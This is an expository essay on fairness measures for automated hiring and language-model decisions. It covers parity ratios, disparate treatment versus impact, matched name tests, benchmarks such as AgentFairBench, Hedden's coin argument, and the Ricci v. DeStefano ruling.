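With the deduction, the model rejects 120 members of group B whose scores would have got them shortlisted in group A. But the parity ratio rises from 0.625 to 1, so an auditor who relied on it would approve the model with the deduction and question the one without it.

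### Treatment, impact and cause

Under US law, the ten-point deduction is disparate treatment because the employer treats people differently based on their group. Disparate impact concerns neutral practices, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement. The parity ratio is relevant to both kinds of claim but proves neither. A disparate-impact case also depends on the employer's justification and the available alternatives.

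Selection rates compare different people, so we also can't use them to answer the causal question of whether a particular person would have received a different decision if they had belonged to another group and everything else relevant had stayed the same.

The causal question is close to the question of disparate treatment, but the answers can differ. An employer might intentionally keep out a racial group by rejecting everyone from a certain postcode, yet changing only an applicant's race would not change the decision. Conversely, a model can learn a penalty that nobody intended. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

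### Matched tests

Since nobody can observe the same person as a member of two groups, a tester can submit two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership. Economists call this a correspondence audit. In the best-known audit, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs that were identical except for distinctively white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names received substantially more callbacks. The same test works on a model, and it needs no ground-truth labels because both applications list the same qualifications.

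Matched tests can reveal effects that cancel out in the selection rates. Suppose a tester submits each of 100 CVs twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model selects both versions of 40 CVs, neither version of 36, only the A version of 12, and only the B version of 12. Both selection rates are 52%, but changing the name changed the decision for 24 CVs. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the tester must also resubmit identical versions to see how many decisions would have changed anyway.

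Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write the CVs. They started with 100 neutral candidates for five jobs, then added signs of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Writing the neutral version first reduces the risk that the language model also changes how qualified a candidate seems. The changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the chosen tolerances. Measures of rank changes and of ranking quality gave borderline results, including one for the neutral CVs. Because those CVs had no added signs of group membership, that result can't be evidence of discrimination, so such thresholds need to be checked against a neutral baseline.

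### AgentFairBench

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used matched tests to study language models that make decisions about people. They invented profiles of 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 patients. Each profile had six versions, identical except for a name that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Each model decided whether to advance the candidate, approve the loan or escalate the patient's case, and also gave a score.

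The prompts asked for a decision in four ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, after an imagined discussion between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, or with the option of requesting more information. A fifth prompt was as long as the reasoning prompt but did not ask for reasoning, to separate the effect of prompt length from that of reasoning. Although the benchmark is about agents, the models made each decision in a single response, without using tools.

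The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They analysed 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt.

An early draft reported a substantial disparity because the range of scores across six names was 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. This was a statistical error, since six random numbers are usually spread more widely than two. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect.

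The corrected analysis shuffles the six names within each profile 10,000 times and recalculates the average score for each group. If the real gap between the highest and lowest averages is larger than nearly all the gaps from the shuffles, the names probably affect the scores. Four of the 34 combinations passed this test after a correction for multiple testing, all of them in hiring. In each, white men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100.

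Only one combination had a parity ratio below 0.8. In it, Sonnet decided directly on job candidates, with 24 profiles run twice for each group of names. It advanced candidates with white men's names in 24 of 48 decisions (0.500) and those with Black women's names in 31 of 48 (0.646), a ratio of 0.774. One more positive decision for a white man's name would have raised the ratio to 0.81. This combination was also among the four that passed the shuffling test, so the names probably affected its scores, but the ratio is too imprecise to show how much they affect selection.

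Morla and colleagues give several other reasons for caution:

- They chose the profiles deliberately, so the selection rates don't describe any real group of applicants.
- Names also suggest social class and, for the Hispanic names, immigration. With five names per group, the test can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names.
- The shuffling test shows that the groups differ but doesn't establish which one is disadvantaged. Two further combinations just missed significance, and one of them had Black men's names lowest.
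- The tests could reliably detect only large effects, so the lack of significant results in lending and triage doesn't rule out moderate ones.

They call the benchmark "a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit". An employer would still have to measure selection rates among its real applicants.

### What matched tests miss

A matched test can't detect a neutral criterion that excludes a larger share of one group, because the two versions of an application either both meet it or both fail it. Suppose an employer shortlists everyone with a diploma, and 360 of group A's 600 applicants have one, as do 120 of group B's 400. The table compares this rule with the ten-point deduction.

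| Practice | Parity ratio | Decisions that would change with the person's group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-point deduction for group B | 1 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Diploma requirement | 0.50 | 0 of 1,000 |

The deduction affects the 300 people who scored 70 to 79. The 180 in A would be rejected if they belonged to B, and the 120 in B would be shortlisted if they belonged to A. A matched test would detect the deduction but miss the diploma requirement, and the parity ratio would do the reverse, so an auditor should use both when possible.

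Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found the same limit in real data. The method replaces a person's protected characteristics, and close substitutes for them, with those of the favoured group, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Unlike a ratio, this shows which decisions to review. In the Adult census data, correcting the flagged decisions raised the parity ratio considerably, but not to the legal standard. The features that counted as merit, such as education and weekly working hours, were correlated with group membership.

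Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can vary race or sex alone. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes comparing pairs of people who are alike in every respect except the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that this treats race as separable from everything correlated with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that view. They argue that if society steers men into mathematics and women away from it, a model that favours mathematics graduates is responding to sex even if its data doesn't include the applicants' sex. Weinberger replies that a causal test can still vary the signals of race or sex. A name test does this, but its result measures only the effect of the signal, not the effect of sex on a woman's earlier chances of studying mathematics.

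### Hedden's coins

The objection that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor applies only when base rates differ. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that parity isn't necessary for fairness even when base rates are equal. One example of a perfectly fair algorithm that violates parity would be enough to prove this.

Everyone in the example receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. The algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, the results are:

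| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of predicted heads that were right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best possible information, yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires a score of 0.75 to mean a 75% chance in either room.

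The parity ratio here is 0.83, but it could be much lower. If everyone in one room had a coin labelled 0.51, and half the people in the other had coins labelled 0.9 and half 0.12, both rooms would have an average chance of heads of 0.51. The algorithm would predict heads for everyone in the first room but only half the people in the second, so the parity ratio would be 0.5.

Hedden concedes that rooms differ from races. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and the room doesn't affect the coin. The argument is also about predictions, and a fair prediction can still be used to make an unfair decision.

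Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example covers only an unusual kind of prediction. You can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it repeatedly, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it estimates the risk from what similar people did. They argue that predicting this way conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions on how errors affect people. Hedden's example leaves open whether a statistical criterion could be one of those conditions.

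Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, responds by changing the example. In the new version, a factory makes coins in batches, the coins in each batch share a bias, and someone labels each coin using earlier tosses of other coins from its batch. Society then uses the predictions to distribute scarce goods that it has decided to allocate by lottery. The predictions now rely on data from other coins but still seem fair. This may not satisfy Viganò and colleagues, because they object to judging a person by other people's behaviour, and a coin has no claim to be judged on its own record.

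Others object to leaving out history. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on others. Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that would let them show they are good risks. These replies mostly support criteria based on accuracy or errors, and do little to show that selection rates must be equal. Hedden says that requirement was already widely rejected.

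Fleisher proposes treating all criteria like demographic parity as evidence that can be outweighed. How strong the evidence is depends on what else the auditor knows. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring models penalise group B, and 12 of those 20 have a parity ratio below 0.8. Of the other 80, 24 have a ratio that low because of differences between applicants. A model with a low ratio then has a 33% chance (12/36) of penalising B, up from 20%, and a model with a higher ratio has a 12.5% chance (8/64). If qualifications differed so much that 48 of the 80 had a low ratio, the chance would be 20% whether the ratio was low or high, so the ratio would provide no evidence.

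### When equalising the rates is discrimination

An employer that bases a decision on race to close a gap may commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that New Haven did this when it discarded the results of its firefighters' promotion exams. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were all white.

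The Court held by five votes to four that discarding both sets of results was disparate treatment, even though the decision applied to every candidate. The city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, and people who had earned a chance of promotion lost it. An employer can do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a large statistical gap alone is not enough.

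Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race. If an employer shortlists members of group A who score at least 70 and members of group B who score at least 60, the effect is the same as giving everyone in B ten extra points. Separate cut-offs are the simplest way to equalise selection rates, but they are therefore especially risky legally in hiring.

The law is less clear on changing a model before anyone applies. Under *Ricci*, employers designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion is stricter, treating even race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, training a model to equalise selection rates could be unlawful even if the finished model never used anyone's race. Dropping a feature because it doesn't predict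 job performance is easier to defend, since the employer would have a reason to drop it whatever the effect on selection rates.

### Where the measure does not apply

Demographic parity assumes that every group should have the same chance of an outcome, but in some tasks the correct answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that bans headwear at work. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion, so the shop may have to accept a hijab but can refuse a baseball cap. A language model that gave the same answer for both would satisfy parity but misstate the law.

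"Fairness through Difference Awareness" reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment of groups. The paper introduces a benchmark of 16,000 questions, half of which have a right answer that distinguishes between groups, so a model can't do well by always or never making a distinction. Tests on ten models showed that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising relevant differences. Some questions concern facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country. Others depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party, and a low score on these may reflect a disagreement about values.

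Selection rates are also undefined when a model invents people instead of deciding about them. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. There were no applicants, so nobody can calculate what share of the women or men the model selected. An auditor can only compare the share of women among the characters with a target, and has to justify the choice of target. It could be women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%), or an equal split (50%).

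Zheng and colleagues argue for using population shares as the target when a prompt names only a role and a place, because the character then represents that place's public. Matching the current workforce would need a separate reason, such as simulating a real labour market. Choosing between population shares and equal shares makes little difference for the sex of chief executives but can make a large difference for religion, race or sexual orientation, where equal shares are far from the population's. They measured the distance between the characters and the target on a scale from 0 to 1, using 51,840 outputs covering 12 places and six roles. Switching the target from population shares to equal shares changed the distance for individual combinations of place, role and characteristic by about 0.3 on average, for the same characters.
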